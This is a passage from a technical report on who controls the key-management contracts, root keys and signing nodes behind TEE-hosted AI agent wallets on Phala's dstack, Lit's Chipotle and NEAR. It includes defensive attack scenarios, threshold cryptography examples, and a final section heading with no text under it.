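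Lit also tells auditors to check the history of approvals on the contract's transaction page on Basescan, a website for browsing Base. Such websites usually list a transaction under the address that received it. An approval by a Safe goes to the Safe first, so the contract's page may not show it. Auditors should also read the Safe's history and the app contract's event log.

In June 2026, Lit's page about the contracts claimed that "no single party (including Lit)" could change the list alone. That month's version of Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* described the signers as four distinct keys under Lit's control. Both statements can be true only if "party" means an individual signer. A Lit employee with one key cannot approve new code alone, which protects against a rogue employee or a stolen laptop. But Lit as an organisation can approve any code, because two of its own signers are enough.

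A later version of *Upgrade Governance* drops the words "including Lit" and explains that Lit's signers control the app contract's Safe. Lit Protocol still writes there that it cannot change the list unilaterally, which is wrong for the organisation as a whole. The June version also stated that Lit's Safe owned the KMS contract. The later version corrects this and names a separate Safe controlled by Phala. Readers could have found the error in June by querying the blockchain, which Lit advises them to do instead of trusting its documentation.

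*Upgrade Governance* describes a second safeguard, in which every release needs both an approval in the Safe and a separate deployment. But Lit controls both steps, since its signers approve the hash and its build system deploys the image. Two signers who wanted Chipotle's keys could approve a program that exports them and arrange for someone to start it on a permitted server. The public would see the new hash but would have no guaranteed time to react.

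Chipotle's arrangement falls short of Phala's recommendations for production. It has four signers instead of five to seven, all from one organisation, and it requires approval from half of them instead of two-thirds, with no delay. Lit Protocol's *Governance Architecture* describes how, on Lit's earlier network, proposed builds go to a public forum for comment before a multisig approves them. Chipotle's contract enforces no comparable pause.

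Lit acknowledges the lack of a delay and suggests that customers who need one run Chipotle themselves. They would deploy their own app contract, choose its owner, and approve each of Lit's releases once they were satisfied with it. Lit's signers would then have no power over that copy's keys. A customer who offered the copy to other people would be in Lit's position, and those users would need to know who owned the customer's contract.

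## Who controls the root key and the nodes that hold it

The owner of an app contract decides which code may receive an agent's keys, but those keys come from a service shared with many other applications. *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes two shared KMS contracts that Phala operates, one on Ethereum and one on Base. Each governs the nodes and operating systems that every app contract created through it depends on. The people who control a KMS contract can reach an agent's keys without changing the agent's own contract.

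### How the first node makes the root key

A new KMS starts as a CVM that has no root key. For its cloud edition, Phala gives three steps to set it up:

1. The operator calls a function named `Onboard.Bootstrap`. The KMS program generates its keys inside the CVM and returns the information needed to attest them.
2. The operator registers this attestation in the KMS contract, if the KMS uses one.
3. The operator calls `/finish`. The KMS restarts and from then on accepts only attested connections.

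Before the restart, the KMS uses plain HTTP and doesn't check who is calling. A stranger could call `Onboard.Bootstrap` first but wouldn't learn the private keys, which stay in the CVM. The greater danger is that someone on the network replaces the reply with the public key and quote of a different KMS. So before registering anything, the operator should check that the quote shows the published KMS build and covers the public key that came with it.

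According to Zhou and colleagues, the KMS contract records the first node's quote, the measurements of the KMS program, and the root's public key. An outsider can use these to check that the published program generated the root key on genuine hardware, and can compare the recorded public key with the one at the end of an agent's signature chain. But the record covers only how the root key was generated, and the nodes have to copy the key afterwards.

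### How other nodes get a copy

Zhou and colleagues call their basic method simple duplication. The operator starts a second KMS node, which sends its quote to a node that already has the root key. The existing node verifies the quote and checks that the new node's measurements are on the approved list. It then sends the new node the whole root key, so both nodes can derive the same keys for every application.

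The new node also needs to verify the existing one. If it accepted a root key from an impostor, the impostor could calculate the wallet keys that the new node gives agents. Comparing the root's public key with the one in the KMS contract would expose the substitution.

The paper is inconsistent about which node can admit others. In one passage, the operator must register each new node in the KMS contract and the first node must verify it. In another, the service can recover the root key as long as any one node is still running. Both can be true only if every node that has the root key can take over the first node's role of verifying new nodes.

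More copies make loss less likely and theft more likely. Suppose each node has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the root key and a 10 percent chance of failing permanently. If these events are independent and nobody replaces failed nodes, the chances over a year are:

| Nodes | At least one leaks the root key | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | about 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | about 5% | 0.001% |

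The percentages are invented, and real nodes are less independent than the table assumes. Nodes that run the same build share its bugs, and one hosting company could switch off all the nodes in its data centre. Still, the table shows why an operator would want several nodes, and why each has to be as secure as a single node would be.

Zhou and colleagues write that they rely on the TEE only to measure the KMS program, not for the fundamental security of key management. That can't be right for simple duplication, because only the TEE keeps a node's host from reading the root key. *Security Model*, in the dstack-cloud documentation, calls the root key "currently a single point of trust within the KMS TEE" and lists dividing it among nodes as a future plan.

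### What the KMS contract's owner can change

Two lists in the KMS contract matter most to an agent. According to Lit Protocol, `kmsAllowedAggregatedMrs` contains the measurements of approved KMS builds, and `allowedOsImages` contains those of approved operating system images. The app contract covers only compose hashes and devices.

The owner of the KMS contract can add an entry to either list. Phala's *Governance Operations* documents `addOsImageHash` for adding an operating system image and `removeOsImageHash` for removing it. Each list gives the owner a different way to obtain an agent's keys.

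### A KMS build that exports the root key

Suppose the agent from the earlier example still has 50,000 dollars in its wallet, but its app contract now belongs to a timelock with a 72-hour delay, and four of six independent signers must approve every change. The people who control the KMS contract want the money and proceed as follows:

1. They modify the open-source KMS program so that it sends any root key it receives to an outside server.
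2. They add the measurement of this build to the KMS contract's list.
3. They start the build in a CVM on genuine TDX hardware, register it as a new node, and request the root keys from an existing one.
4. The existing node verifies the quote, finds the measurement on the list, and sends the root keys.
5. They calculate the agent's wallet key from the root signing key, the app_id, and the path in the agent's published code.

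The owner of the app contract could not veto this. Only the KMS contract has to authorize a node to copy the root key, so the six signers would not be asked to approve the copy and the 72-hour delay would never start. An app contract without an owner would offer no more protection. The agent would keep running audited code, and its quotes would remain correct.

The thieves could do the same to every other application on the service and decrypt any copies of those applications' disks. They could also impersonate an agent to its users. According to Zhou and colleagues, dstack's gateway, which forwards users' traffic to applications, accepts an application if its certificate chain ends in the same root certificate as the gateway's. Someone with the root certificate key could produce such a chain on an ordinary computer.

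According to Lit Protocol, the KMS also checks at each boot that its own measurement is on the approved list. This helps if an honest KMS build has lost its approval, but a malicious build can omit the check.

Step 2 would appear on the blockchain as a new 32-byte measurement. An observer would have to connect that measurement to source code to tell it from a routine release. How they could do so depends on how Phala builds the KMS, and accounts differ. Zhou and colleagues mention reproducible builds in one passage but elsewhere describe a build inside a dstack CVM, as does *Verifying TEE Applications*. Phala's whitepaper says GitHub Actions, an automated build service, produces the program. An observer could check a reproducible build by repeating it, but with the other two methods would have to rely on the TEE that ran the build or on GitHub.

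Removing the malicious build from the list afterwards would not undo the exposure of the root key. An auditor therefore has to account for every KMS build the contract has ever permitted, because a single unexplained build would cast doubt on every key derived from that root.

### An operating system that exposes an agent's keys

An attacker who controls the image list can take an agent's keys without the root key. The operating system handles the keys before the agent's containers start, so a modified operating system image can send the keys elsewhere. The attacker would approve the modified image, start it with the agent's app_id and real manifest, and wait for the KMS to release the keys.

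The KMS would find an approved image and a compose hash that the app contract already permits. The attacker may not have to write a new image. If the KMS contract permitted dstack's development image, whoever ran the server could log in and read the keys, though observers could recognise that image by its published hash.

The app contract's device list is a partial obstacle, because the attacker has to use a server on the list unless the contract permits every device. On Phala Cloud, though, the provider's scheduler chooses the server, and Phala's tools add that server's device ID to the list during the first deployment. People at Phala who could approve an image might therefore also be able to start a machine on a permitted server. The list would be a stronger barrier if it permitted only independently operated servers.

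An app contract's owner cannot reject one operating system image while accepting another. An owner who noticed the malicious image could remove every device from the contract. The KMS would then refuse the attacker, but it would also refuse the agent after its next restart. In this example, the removal would also have to wait 72 hours, so it may take effect too late.

Honest owners can cause a similar problem by leaving old images on the list. The host chooses which image to start, so it can select an approved one with a known flaw, such as the firmware that zkSecurity criticised in 2025. Removing a flawed image from the list prevents this, but agents that still use it can't get their keys after a restart until their operators switch to another image.

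On Amazon's Nitro, the image list also determines the agent's code, because a single hash covers the operating system and the application. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* tells developers to register the measurements of a new version in the KMS contract. If someone else owns that contract, they can directly approve a replacement for the agent or refuse to approve a repair.

### Removing entries and replacing the rules

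If the KMS contract's owner removed all operating system image entries, no agent that relied on the contract could obtain its keys when it next started. Agents already running would continue, since the KMS checks them only at boot. The owner would learn no secrets this way, but could stop an agent from ever using its money again.

The owner can also replace the KMS contract's code, because Phala puts the contract behind an upgradeable proxy. What the owner could approve this way depends on whether the KMS reads the app contract directly. Phala writes in its whitepaper that the KMS contract calls the app contract. If the KMS relies on the result from the KMS contract, replacement code could approve any manifest without checking the app contract. *Understanding Onchain KMS* instead describes the KMS as reading the app contract itself. In that case, replacing the KMS contract's code would not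 by itself permit a new compose hash.

The two accounts may describe different versions, or they may simplify the same version. An agent's owner can find out by reading the source code of `auth-eth`, the program that queries the contracts. The first attack is possible under either account, since the KMS contract's owner can still approve a malicious KMS build.

### Who owns Phala's KMS contracts

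Lit Protocol, a customer, identifies the owner of the contract on Base as a Safe that Phala controls. This is the best published information about the contract, and the table compares it with what the documentation establishes about Ethereum.

| | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| KMS contract | Address beginning 0x2f83 | A separate contract that Phala operates |
| Owner | Safe with an address beginning 0x3926 | No owner named |
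| Approvals for a change | Two of three signers | Not stated |
| Delay | None documented | Not stated |

Lit's statement that there is no timelock may refer only to the Safe that owns its app contract. But Lit also reports that a Safe, not a timelock, directly owns the KMS contract. Unless that Safe has an additional restriction, two signers can approve a KMS build or an image with immediate effect.

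This two-of-three arrangement is much weaker than the one Phala recommends to others for production. It meets Phala's minimum threshold of two-thirds, but it has too few signers and no documented delay. Phala recommends two or three signers for systems that are not in production, and even then suggests a delay of one to four hours. If all three signers on Base work for Phala, the contract has no check from outside the company.

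The contract's design does not require more than one signature. Zhou and colleagues say that updates to the KMS need approval from several signers, but one of the governance models Phala lists is a single administrator whose changes take effect immediately. Whether an update needs several signers therefore depends on who owns the particular contract at the time. The Ethereum contract and the one on Base may have different owners.

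Anyone can check the current position on the blockchain. Phala's command-line tool has the commands `phala kms ethereum` and `phala kms base`, which show details of each KMS, according to Phala. Since those details come from the company, the next step is to query the contract through an independent provider:

1. Call `owner()` on the KMS contract to get the owner's address.
2. If the address is a Safe, call `getThreshold()` and `getOwners()` on it to see how many approvals it needs and which addresses can give them.
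3. If the address is a timelock, read its minimum delay and find out who can schedule actions in it.
4. Read the contract's source code for any other role that can change the lists.

The fourth step is necessary because Phala says the KMS contract stores "admin roles" and *Governance Operations* includes a `setAdmin` function. If a contract has an administrator with powers separate from its owner's, calling `owner()` doesn't identify everyone who has power over it. Outsiders have to rely on Phala or Lit for the signers' affiliations.

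### Whether operators can bypass the checks

dstack's project page says of the KMS's checks that "operators cannot bypass these checks". For a hosting company with no signing key, this is a reasonable description, provided that the TEE is secure and the KMS gets true answers about the blockchain. One Phala employee with one key on Base couldn't do it either. But Phala as a company doesn't need to bypass the checks if two of its signers can change what they accept.

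Zhou and colleagues describe rules that "cannot be circumvented by any single entity", including the platform's operators. But according to Lit's account of the Base contract, Phala alone can approve both a malicious KMS build and a malicious image. The claim would be accurate if no organisation had enough signers to reach the threshold.

Phala operates a list of approved operating system images that affects every key release. The list is in the KMS contract, which is on a public blockchain and not on Phala's servers. *Understanding Onchain KMS* explains that Phala operates this contract, but also argues that "There is no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle". Its diagram of a boot shows the compose hash and the device, which the app contract governs, but omits the operating system image.

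With the contract-based service, someone who breaks into Phala's web servers can't alter the lists without the signers' keys. Any alteration also leaves a permanent public record, which the default Cloud KMS does not provide. Phala could still abuse the contract-based service, but doing so would be riskier for the company and easier to prove afterwards.

With Lit's Chipotle, for example, an owner has to trust signers at both Lit and Phala. Two of Lit's four signers can approve new code that uses Chipotle's keys. Two of Phala's three can approve a KMS build that exports the root key, from which they could calculate the same keys. Neither pair needs the other's consent, so Phala's signers could still get the keys even if Lit required all four of its own signers to approve new code.

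Phala could narrow this gap by transferring the KMS contract to a timelock under a multisig that included customers or independent auditors. A 72-hour delay would give agents time to move their money to wallets whose keys did not come from this KMS before a new build could receive the root key. As with an app contract, removing flawed entries would need to be exempt from the delay.

### If the nodes disappear

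dstack advertises that an application's keys survive hardware failure. This is true when the agent's server fails, and also when one KMS node fails and another still has the root key. If every copy of the root key is gone, nobody can recompute the keys derived from it.

The private root key can't be recovered from the blockchain, because the KMS contract records the public key, not the private one. Phala could use the measurements and source code to start an identical KMS program, but that program would generate a different root key.

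A backup of a node's disk might not help either. A KMS node can't derive its disk key from the root key while the root key is still encrypted on that disk. It presumably gets the disk key from a local provider tied to the machine, as dstack's other mode does. If so, a node can recover on the same machine after a power cut, but nobody can open its disk on another machine, so a replacement node has to get the root key from a surviving one.

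Zhou and colleagues describe how an application can store encrypted backups of its data with an outside company. The agent needs the KMS to decrypt them. The paper describes no separate backup of the root key. An unencrypted copy in a safe would protect against losing the nodes, but anyone who opened the safe could derive every agent's keys. Running more nodes with different hosting companies and in different regions is a better precaution, though each node is another place the root key could leak from.

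If all the KMS nodes disappeared, a running agent would not fail immediately, because it already has its keys. It could still sign transactions that move its money to a wallet independent of the KMS. The code already running would have to support this, because a new version would need to request the keys again. The agent's host could restart the machine at any time, and any money not yet moved would then be out of reach.

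Phala could also go out of business while some nodes kept running. Agents would keep receiving keys, but if the signers were unavailable, nobody could approve a new KMS build or operating system image. The existing versions would stay in use, and any flaws researchers later found in them would remain unfixed. New server hardware might eventually need an image that had not been approved.

A customer with a lot at stake could ask Phala for permission to run a KMS node with an approved build. The TEE would keep the customer from reading the root key, and the node could supply keys to the customer's agents if Phala's nodes shut down. Other customers might object, because a successful attack on that node's hardware would expose their agents too.

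### Moving an agent to another KMS

An agent's owner who doesn't want to depend on Phala's signers can run a separate KMS. Phala lets whoever deploys a KMS contract choose its owner and transfer ownership later. The agent would then share a root key only with applications its owner has chosen. But that owner would gain both of Phala's powers over the agent's keys, so the agent's users would be no safer unless independent people controlled the new contract.

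An agent's existing keys don't move with it to a new KMS. The new KMS has a different root key, so it derives different keys even from the same app_id and code. Phala could preserve the old keys by copying its root key to the new KMS, but that would expose all its other customers to the new KMS's owner.

The agent could carry over individual keys if its code allowed this. The old version would verify an attestation quote from the agent's new CVM, then send the wallet key over an encrypted connection that ended inside that CVM. The new CVM would store the key on a disk encrypted with a key from the new KMS. The wallet's address would stay the same, which matters if other contracts depend on it.

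However, anyone who has or later obtains the old root key could still calculate that wallet key. The old KMS would also keep releasing the wallet key to any machine that satisfied the old contracts. To escape Phala's control, the agent has to create a wallet under the new KMS and move its money there. It also has to replace the old address wherever that address has authority, such as in contracts that accept its signature. It can re-encrypt its files under a new key, but it can't re-encrypt copies of the old disk that a host has kept.

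## Splitting the root key among several nodes

A threshold scheme lets a KMS run on several nodes without giving any of them the whole root key. It divides the key into n shares, one per node, so that any t nodes can use the key together, while fewer than t shares reveal nothing about it. A single bad node could no longer expose every agent's keys, but splitting the root key would not change who may request its use.

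### Shamir's secret sharing

Most threshold schemes build on a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a simple example, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Two points on the line are enough to find the secret, but one isn't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

The following example works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. (Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits.) The secret is 13. Whoever splits it picks a random slope, here 5, and gives node x the value of the line at x:

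    f(x) = 13 + 5x  (mod 17)

    node 1:  13 + 5  = 18, which leaves 1
    node 2:  13 + 10 = 23, which leaves 6
    node 3:  13 + 15 = 28, which leaves 11

Any two nodes can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by fixed numbers, called Lagrange coefficients, and adding the results. The coefficients depend only on which nodes take part:

    nodes 1 and 2:   2·1  −  6    = −4, which is 13
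    nodes 2 and 3:   3·6  − 2·11  = −4, which is 13
    nodes 1 and 3:  10·1  + 8·11  = 98, which leaves 13

From its own share, node 1 can work out only that the secret and the slope add up to 1 modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1, and if the secret were 7, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so the share doesn't narrow down the secret, however much computing power node 1 has. To require t nodes instead of two, the scheme uses a curve that t points determine.

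In this example, somebody knew the 13 before splitting it. Distributed key generation avoids that. Each node draws a random line, sends every other node one point on it, and then adds up the points it has received. Each sum is a share of a secret that no node has calculated.

Splitting the root key reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of loss. With the invented figures used earlier, keeping a full copy on each of five nodes gave about a 5 percent chance per year that the key would leak and a 0.001 percent chance that it would be lost. Splitting the key so that any three of the five nodes can use it lowers the chance of a leak to about 0.001 percent but raises the chance of loss to almost 0.9 percent, because the key is lost once three nodes have failed.

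### Refreshing the shares

An attacker doesn't have to break into two nodes on the same day. They could copy node 1's share in January and wait until June for a chance at node 2. To spoil this plan, the nodes can change their shares without changing the secret, by adding a line that passes through zero. Suppose they add 3x:

    g(x) = 13 + 8x  (mod 17)

    new shares:  4, 12 and 3

Nodes 1 and 2 still recover 13, because 2·4 − 12 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. But if the attacker combines the share copied from node 1 in January with node 2's new share, the result is 2·1 − 12 = −10, which is 7 instead of 13.

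This works only if nobody knows the added line. An attacker who knew it was 3x could add 3 to the stolen share and bring it up to date, so the nodes have to generate the line jointly. They must also erase their old shares, since any two of those still give 13.

In the three-of-five example, a thief has about a 0.75 percent chance of collecting enough shares over ten years if the nodes never refresh them. If the nodes refresh the shares every year, the thief needs three leaks within the same year, and the chance over the decade falls to about 0.01 percent.

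Removing a node from the group also requires refreshing the shares. *TeeDAO* (2026), a design for services that spread secrets over several kinds of TEE, warns that a group may expel a compromised machine but leave it with a working share. To prevent this, it ties a node's vote, share and right to take part in computations to one certified list of members.

### What the nodes do with their shares

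The shares alone don't give an agent a key. A service can rebuild the root key when an agent makes a request, or its nodes can work together to derive the agent's key or sign for the agent.

To rebuild the root key, t nodes send their shares to one enclave, which combines them, runs the usual derivation and erases everything. This would suit dstack because its HKDF formulas could stay the same and existing wallets would keep their addresses. But splitting would protect the root key only while it is not in use, because anyone who could read the enclave's memory while it held the root key would get that key, and with it the keys of every agent.

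Joint derivation avoids this moment, but HKDF is badly suited to it. Hashing each share separately gives results that do not combine into the hash of the secret. A distributed pseudorandom function is built so that they do. To anyone without the secret, its outputs look random, and each node can calculate its part of an output from its own share. *Ekiden* (2018), a design for smart contracts with private data, describes one. With s as the root secret and an agent's app_id as the input, it becomes:

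    agent's key   = H(app_id)^s
    node i sends    y_i = H(app_id)^(s_i)
    agent's key   = y_1^λ1 · y_2^λ2 · … · y_t^λt

H turns the app_id into an element of a mathematical group, s_i is node i's share, and each λ is a Lagrange coefficient. If h is H(app_id) and the shares are those from the first example, node 1 sends h^1 and node 2 sends h^6. Combining them gives h^(2·1 − 6) = h^(−4), which equals h^13 in a group of 17 elements. The agent now has the key for the secret 13 without anyone having calculated 13.

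NEAR One built a service of this kind, called confidential key derivation, and announced it in February 2026. It uses elliptic curves, for which mathematicians write multiplication instead of powers, so the key is the root secret times H(pk, app_id), where pk is the network's public key. A request goes as follows:

1. The application creates a temporary key pair in its TEE and sends the public half, with its attestation, to a smart contract that its developer has deployed.
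2. The developer's contract checks the attestation and calls the network's contract, which takes the caller's account name as the app_id.
3. Each node calculates its part of the key and encrypts it to the application's temporary public key.
4. One node, the coordinator, combines the encrypted parts and returns the result through the blockchain.
5. The application decrypts the key and checks it against the network's public key.

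Without the check in step 5, a dishonest coordinator could ignore the other nodes' parts and send values that decrypt to a key it chose. The agent would then put its money in a wallet the coordinator could empty. The correct key is also the network's signature on the app_id, which the coordinator can't forge.

Joint derivation still delivers a whole key to the agent's machine, so anyone who breaks into that machine can copy the key and keep it. *Ekiden* deals with this by replacing keys at regular intervals and limiting how many each machine can request. That works well for encrypted messages, but an agent's wallet can't change its key without changing its address.

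With joint signing, the agent sends the nodes a transaction and they return only a signature. The wallet's private key never exists on any machine. The table shows what an attacker gains under each design.

| Attacker controls | Root key rebuilt | Key derived jointly | Transactions signed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than t nodes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The machine that combines the parts | Every agent's keys | An encrypted key it cannot open | A signature the agent requested |
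| The agent's machine | That agent's keys | That agent's keys | That agent's signatures, while it has access |
| t nodes | Every agent's keys | Every agent's keys | Every agent's keys |

The second row assumes that the nodes use NEAR One's encrypted version of joint derivation and that the agent checks the result. Joint signing protects only signing keys. An agent has to read its disk key and email password to use them, so a service that signs for the agent's wallet still has to deliver those secrets whole.

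### dstack's multi-party version

Zhou and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that they have developed two versions of the KMS. One copies the root key to every node. They say the other splits the key among the nodes using Shamir's scheme, so that an attacker who compromised up to t − 1 nodes would not learn it, and that this version can refresh the shares without changing any application's keys. Phala repeats both claims in the whitepaper on its documentation site.

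The paper describes derivation by HKDF and says the service is simple enough for multi-party computation to be fast, but it doesn't explain how the split version derives an agent's keys. The nodes might rebuild the root key in one enclave, or jointly evaluate HKDF using a general protocol for computing on shared data, which is possible but much slower than the pseudorandom function above. In the first case, one broken enclave could still expose every agent's keys, so an owner would want to know which method is used.

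The documentation for the software people can deploy still describes an undivided key. *Security Model* lists multi-party computation only as a future plan, and the KMS in dstack's walkthrough for Google's cloud stores both root keys whole. In dstack's deployment guide, a new node either creates root keys or copies them from another node. Phala's page about key delivery mentions multi-party key generation only as a topic of the design documents it links to.

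Those design documents don't describe the system as finished either. In their protocol draft, Zhou and Yin write that the service "can use" threshold generation and derivation.

The dstack paper describes a multi-party design and says it has been implemented, but there appears to be no public evidence that Phala's live service uses it. The implementation may be a prototype that Phala never released. Until Phala shows otherwise, an agent's owner should assume that each KMS node has the whole root key. The source code of the KMS build listed in the KMS contract would show whether the key is split, but the published root public key would not, because it looks the same either way.

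Phala would also have trouble converting a running service to a split root key. If it generated a new root key in shares, every agent would get new keys and a new wallet address. If it split the existing root key, the addresses would stay the same, but every old node would have to destroy its full copy. Even then, a hosting company might have a backup of an old node's encrypted disk, so the old copies would remain a risk.

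### Wallets that several nodes sign for

Joint signing is in use on the NEAR blockchain, where the service is called chain signatures. It lets an account on NEAR, including a smart contract, control wallets on Bitcoin, Ethereum and other chains. NEAR derives each wallet's address from the account's name, a path such as `ethereum-1`, and the public key of the signing network. The method is additive:

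    wallet's private key = root key + tweak
    wallet's public key  = root public key + tweak · G

The tweak is a number calculated from the account name and the path, and G is a fixed point on the curve. Anyone can calculate the second line and so find the wallet's address. Without ever calculating the first line, each node adds the tweak to its share of the root key to get a share of the wallet's key. With a tweak of 2, the shares 1, 6 and 11 become 3, 8 and 13. Nodes 1 and 2 would then recover 2·3 − 8 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. This equals the root key, 13, plus the tweak.

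This derivation would be dangerous in dstack because anyone with one of these wallet keys could subtract the public tweak to get the whole network's root key, which they couldn't calculate from an HKDF-derived key. The method is safe only as long as no machine ever holds a key derived this way.

To make a payment, an account calls the function `sign` on a contract named `v1.signer`, passing it the transaction and the path. The nodes watch the blockchain for such calls. According to NEAR's *MPC*, the repository of the node software, the nodes do most of the work in advance, so signing takes one round of messages. They return the signature through the contract.

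Shade Agents, NEAR's framework for AI agents, put this service behind a contract that checks the agent's code. NEAR's *Shade Agents*, the announcement, describes a group of machines that control one key together through chain signatures. NEAR's *Agent Contract* explains the steps:

1. The developer deploys an agent contract and names an owner. The owner approves the measurements of the agent's code and the processors it may run on.
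2. An agent starts in a TEE, creates a temporary key pair for its own NEAR account, and registers with an attestation that contains the account's name.
3. When the agent wants to pay somebody, it calls `request_signature` on the agent contract.
4. The contract checks that the registration has not expired and that the code and the processor are still approved. It then asks the signing network for the signature.

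The wallet belongs to the agent contract, so a replacement machine can register and keep using the same address. Step 4 also lets an owner cut off machines that are already running, which dstack's app contract cannot do. Once the owner removes a Shade Agent's measurements, the agent gets no further signatures, and it cannot sign for itself because it never had the wallet's key.

The contract can also limit the agent. If the developer puts the earlier example's limit of 100 dollars a day per recipient in the agent contract, the limit still applies after somebody breaks into the agent's TEE. NEAR recommends building transactions inside the contract for this reason.

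Shade Agents is better treated as an example than as a product to build on. NEAR has not maintained the framework since 19 April 2026 and tells developers not to use it. According to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, teams that still run it are responsible for any fixes. NEAR's *Security Considerations* warned that the framework had not been formally audited. Chain signatures is a separate service and continues to operate.

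### Who runs NEAR's nodes

Independent companies run most of the signing nodes, and their names are on the blockchain. In notes on the network's cryptography, alinush (2026) counted eight operators on 1 May 2026, any five of whom could sign. They included the node-hosting companies Everstake and Stakin. Two others, NEAR One and Aurora, were connected to NEAR. These two would need at least three other operators to misuse the root key.

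A vote of the existing operators can add or remove a member or change the threshold. The record of those votes shows how the group has changed:

| Change took effect | Operators | Needed to sign | Change in membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 8 | 5 | Earliest vote on record |
| 17 September 2025 | 10 | 7 | Two joined |
| 21 November 2025 | 9 | 6 | One left |
| 3 March 2026 | 8 | 5 | One left |

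The nodes received new shares at each of these changes, and only then. alinush considered this a serious weakness, because a patient attacker could collect shares one by one, and any share stolen after 3 March was still valid two months later. The software for replacing shares already existed, so the operators could have run it on a schedule.

Old shares are also a risk. The root key stayed the same, so seven of the ten operators from September 2025 could still recover it together if they kept their shares from that time. They could include a company that has since left the network.

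In May 2026, the nodes on the main network were not using TEEs, so an operator's administrator could presumably read that operator's share. NEAR One's *NEAR MPC*, a later overview of the network, says that a TEE keeps operators from reading their own shares and displays a live count of those that use one. Anyone who relies on this protection should check that at least n − t + 1 operators (four out of eight) use a TEE, because with fewer, five operators without TEEs could still combine their shares.

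Four operators could also stop the service by refusing to sign, since only four others would remain. That would freeze every agent's wallet without revealing a key.

### Honest nodes still obey the contract

Splitting the root key protects an agent against fewer than t dishonest or broken nodes. However, the owner of the contract that approves the agent's code could recover the agent's keys even if every node is honest.

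Suppose a KMS has seven nodes run by seven honest organisations, and any five of them can together derive an agent's keys. The developer from the earlier example owns the app contract and approves the version with no payment limit in order to take the 50,000 dollars in the agent's wallet. Each node checks the attestation, finds the new compose hash in the contract, and contributes its part of the key, as it should. The nodes keep the root key safe, but this doesn't protect the agent's users from the developer.

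With joint signing, the new version never has the private key, so the developer can't keep a copy, and an owner could end that version's access at once by removing it. Before then, however, the version would need only one signature to move 50,000 dollars.

In NEAR's reference contract, the owner can replace the approved measurements, the list of processors, and the contract's own code, including any spending limit in it. NEAR recommends a multisig as owner. It warns that anyone with an access key to the contract's account can withdraw the agent's funds, so developers have to delete those keys before launch. The contract also has a test mode that accepts listed accounts without attestation, and NEAR advises developers to remove that code.

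A contract with a spending limit, no owner and no access keys would give a much stronger guarantee. Neither a later version of the agent nor someone who broke into its TEE could spend more than the limit. dstack can't guarantee this with derived keys, because a program that has the whole key can sign without a contract's approval. However, nobody could correct an error in the contract's limit.

A developer could get an agent's key even more easily under NEAR One's key derivation, because the nodes leave the attestation check to the developer's contract. A developer who can change that contract could remove the check, send a temporary public key made on a laptop, and receive the agent's key there. NEAR One's list of possible attackers includes a developer who tries to get the network's root key or other applications' keys, but not one who tries to get their own application's key.

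OutLayer, which manages wallets for AI agents, sells this as a feature. NEAR's nodes jointly derive a master key for each customer, and OutLayer manages the customer's wallets from that key. OutLayer's *MPC Vaults* tells customers that nobody sees the master key, but also that they can take over the vault and "use the master manually". The nodes then derive the same master key for the customer as before. The takeover is permanent, and OutLayer stops serving the vault. This protects the customer if OutLayer closes down, but it is a risk for anyone who has left money with the customer's agent, because the customer can take the key out of the TEE even when every node follows the rules.

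### One company, or several that collude

Requiring a threshold of nodes to cooperate does not restrain a company that runs all of them. EigenLabs would be in this position if it split its key but remained the only operator. *SoK* (2022), a survey of smart contracts that use TEEs, argues more broadly that an independent key service concentrates control even when a committee of nodes runs it.

Whoever admits the nodes can also control the root key. If one owner could change the rules for nodes in the seven-node example, that owner could admit five nodes running a modified KMS build. The honest nodes would issue shares to the new nodes because the contract's rules required it, and the new nodes could combine their shares to recover the key. For the threshold to protect an agent, changing the node list must therefore be as hard as reaching the threshold. NEAR meets this condition better than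 a contract with one owner would, because its operators vote on their own membership.

Independent operators may still run the same software. In an audit of NEAR's signing nodes, the security firm Trail of Bits found a weakness in the build system that, according to alinush, could have let an attacker release a malicious program, though the auditors rated the attack difficult. If five operators had installed it, the attacker would have had five shares without bribing anyone. NEAR's software supports reproducible builds, so a careful operator can compare a release with its source code before installing it. The audit did not cover the library that performs most of the signing, and every node on the main network used that library at the time. Sharing one type of processor creates the same kind of weakness, so *TeeDAO* mixes several types.

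Operators might also agree to steal the key. Working TEEs would make that harder, and Zhou and Yin suggested that operators deposit money they would lose for misbehaviour. But five operators can combine their shares on a private computer without leaving a trace, so there may be no evidence to punish them on until they use the key.

If the operators derive an agent's wallet key, the theft looks like any payment the agent might have made. Under chain signatures, however, every legitimate signature begins with a public call to `v1.signer`. A payment from the agent's wallet with no matching call would show that somebody had signed outside the system, but it wouldn't identify the operators or recover the money.

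## Broken hardware and key rotation

dstack's checks on a machine all depend on its attestation quote. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment can forge one. A forged quote can obtain an agent's keys without any new approval from a contract's owner and without a transaction that outsiders could notice. The usual remedy for stolen keys is to replace them, which works much better for an encrypted disk than for a wallet.

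### What a forged quote can obtain

Every Intel server with TDX has a provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies. This key certifies the one that signs the server's quotes. Someone who copies the provisioning certification key can sign quotes on an ordinary computer and put any measurements in them.

The measurements that the KMS accepts are publicly listed in the KMS contract and the app contract. A forger would get the keys of the agent in the earlier examples by claiming to run an approved image and version 1 of the code, with compose hash H1. Both are on the KMS's lists, so it would send the keys to a program outside any TEE.

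The forger doesn't need a malicious version 2, so they don't need approval from the app contract's six signers or have to wait out its 72-hour timelock. A contract without an owner would not help either, because H1 would stay permitted forever.

A forger could use the same method to get the root key, by claiming to be a new KMS node running an approved build and asking an existing node for a copy. The forger could use the measurements of an honest build, whereas the people who control the KMS contract would have to approve a malicious build in public to get the key. If the contract also has to list each node individually, as Zhou and colleagues write in one passage, the forger would have to impersonate a listed node. Either way, the forger needs a network connection to the KMS.

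### The attacks of 2025

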